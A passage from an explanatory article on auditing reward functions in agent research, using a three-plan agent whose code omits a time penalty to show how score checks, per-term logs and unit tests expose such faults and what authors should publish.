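| 0.3 | 4.0, 6.0, 5.8 | B | 7.0, 7.2, 5.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 2.0, 5.2, 5.8 | **C** | 7.0, 7.2, 5.8 | **B** |

The equation and the code both give plan B at the published weight of 0.1 and at 0.3, so the agent's choice doesn't reveal a fault at either weight. Raising the weight to 0.5 reveals one, because the equation then gives plan C while the code still gives B. This test works only because the auditor knows that the breakpoint is 0.35.

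Checking the scores is faster. Unlike a knock-out, this audit tests whether the program calculates the published formula, and the scores show that directly. At a weight of 0.1, the code's scores are too high by 1.0 for plan A, 0.4 for plan B and 0 for plan C. Each error is exactly a tenth of the minutes the plan takes, so the minutes term must be missing.

An auditor who checked only plan C would find nothing wrong, because it does take zero minutes. A test case therefore has to give every term a nonzero value.

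A reader can then print each term's input and its weighted value. If the input is zero minutes for all three plans, the program is reading the time incorrectly. If the inputs are 10, 4 and 0 minutes but every weighted value is zero, the weight is wrong.

The fault matters even though the equation and the code agree at the published weight. Suppose a fourth option succeeds 80% of the time, costs $0.70 and takes an hour of the other agent's time. It scores 8 − 0.7 − 6 = 1.3 under the equation, against 6.8 for plan B. In the code it scores 7.3, against 7.2 for B, so the agent would choose it and use an hour of the other agent's time to save ten cents.

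An auditor can recalculate a trained agent's reward, though not its behaviour, from a single recorded step in which every term should be active. The auditor puts the recorded quantities into the published formula and compares the result with the reward the training program received.

### What authors should publish

Authors can do most of this work for their readers. The table lists what they should publish, with the three-plan agent as an example.

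| Item | For the three-plan agent |
|---|---|
| Objective as executed | 10S − 1C − 0.1H, calculated once per plan; the highest score wins |
| Units | Success rate from 0 to 1, US dollars, minutes |
| Effective weights | 10, 1 and 0.1, with no rescaling |
| Clipping | None |
| Per-term logs | For plan B: 8.0, −0.8 and −0.4 |
| Unit tests | One for each term |

The objective as executed is the formula the program applied, including any step that a simplified equation would leave out. Authors should name the exact version of the code and of any software that supplies an input, since a simulator update alone removed Ant's contact cost. If the objective has a KL penalty, they should also state which estimator they used and whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss.

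When the program rescales the terms, the stated weights give the wrong trade-offs between them, so readers need the effective weights. If the scale changes during training, as in GRPO, one set of effective weights is not enough. Authors can instead publish the divisors over the course of training, or at least their range.

Readers need to know the clipping limits, whether they apply to each term or to the total, and how often the program reached them. A limit that affects one step in 10,000 hardly matters, but one that affects half the steps can make penalties disappear for much of the training.

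Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit experiment logs with their papers, so that reviewers can check whether the two agree. Most training software already produces logs, and sharing them rarely raises the privacy or licensing problems that stop some teams from releasing code. This would help because the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at the five leading conferences Hicsonmez and colleagues studied. For a weighted objective, the logs should record each term before and after weighting, and the total before and after clipping.

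For a weighted objective, such logs are useful only if they record each term separately. In a log for the faulty three-plan agent, a total of 7.2 for plan B would not look suspicious, but a minutes column showing zero for every plan would.

Authors could also have AI agents search for contradictions before submitting a paper, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Their full workflow, which also repairs the code and runs the experiments, cost about $140 per paper in model fees, excluding computing time. It can miss mistakes or introduce new ones, so authors would still have to check the results.

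A unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of code gives the expected answer. For each term, the test changes one quantity, leaves the others alone and checks how much the total moves. Starting from plan B, the tests could be:

| Change | Expected change in U | Result from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Cost rises by $1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
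| Other agent loses ten more minutes | −1.0 | 0 |

The third test exposes the fault only if it changes the time in the planner's record and lets the program read it from there. A test that gave ten minutes directly to the scoring function would pass, because the function's formula is correct. Similarly, a test of Ant's contact cost should put the simulated robot on the ground and check that the penalty is above zero. A test that fed made-up forces into the reward formula would have passed throughout the years when the real forces were missing.
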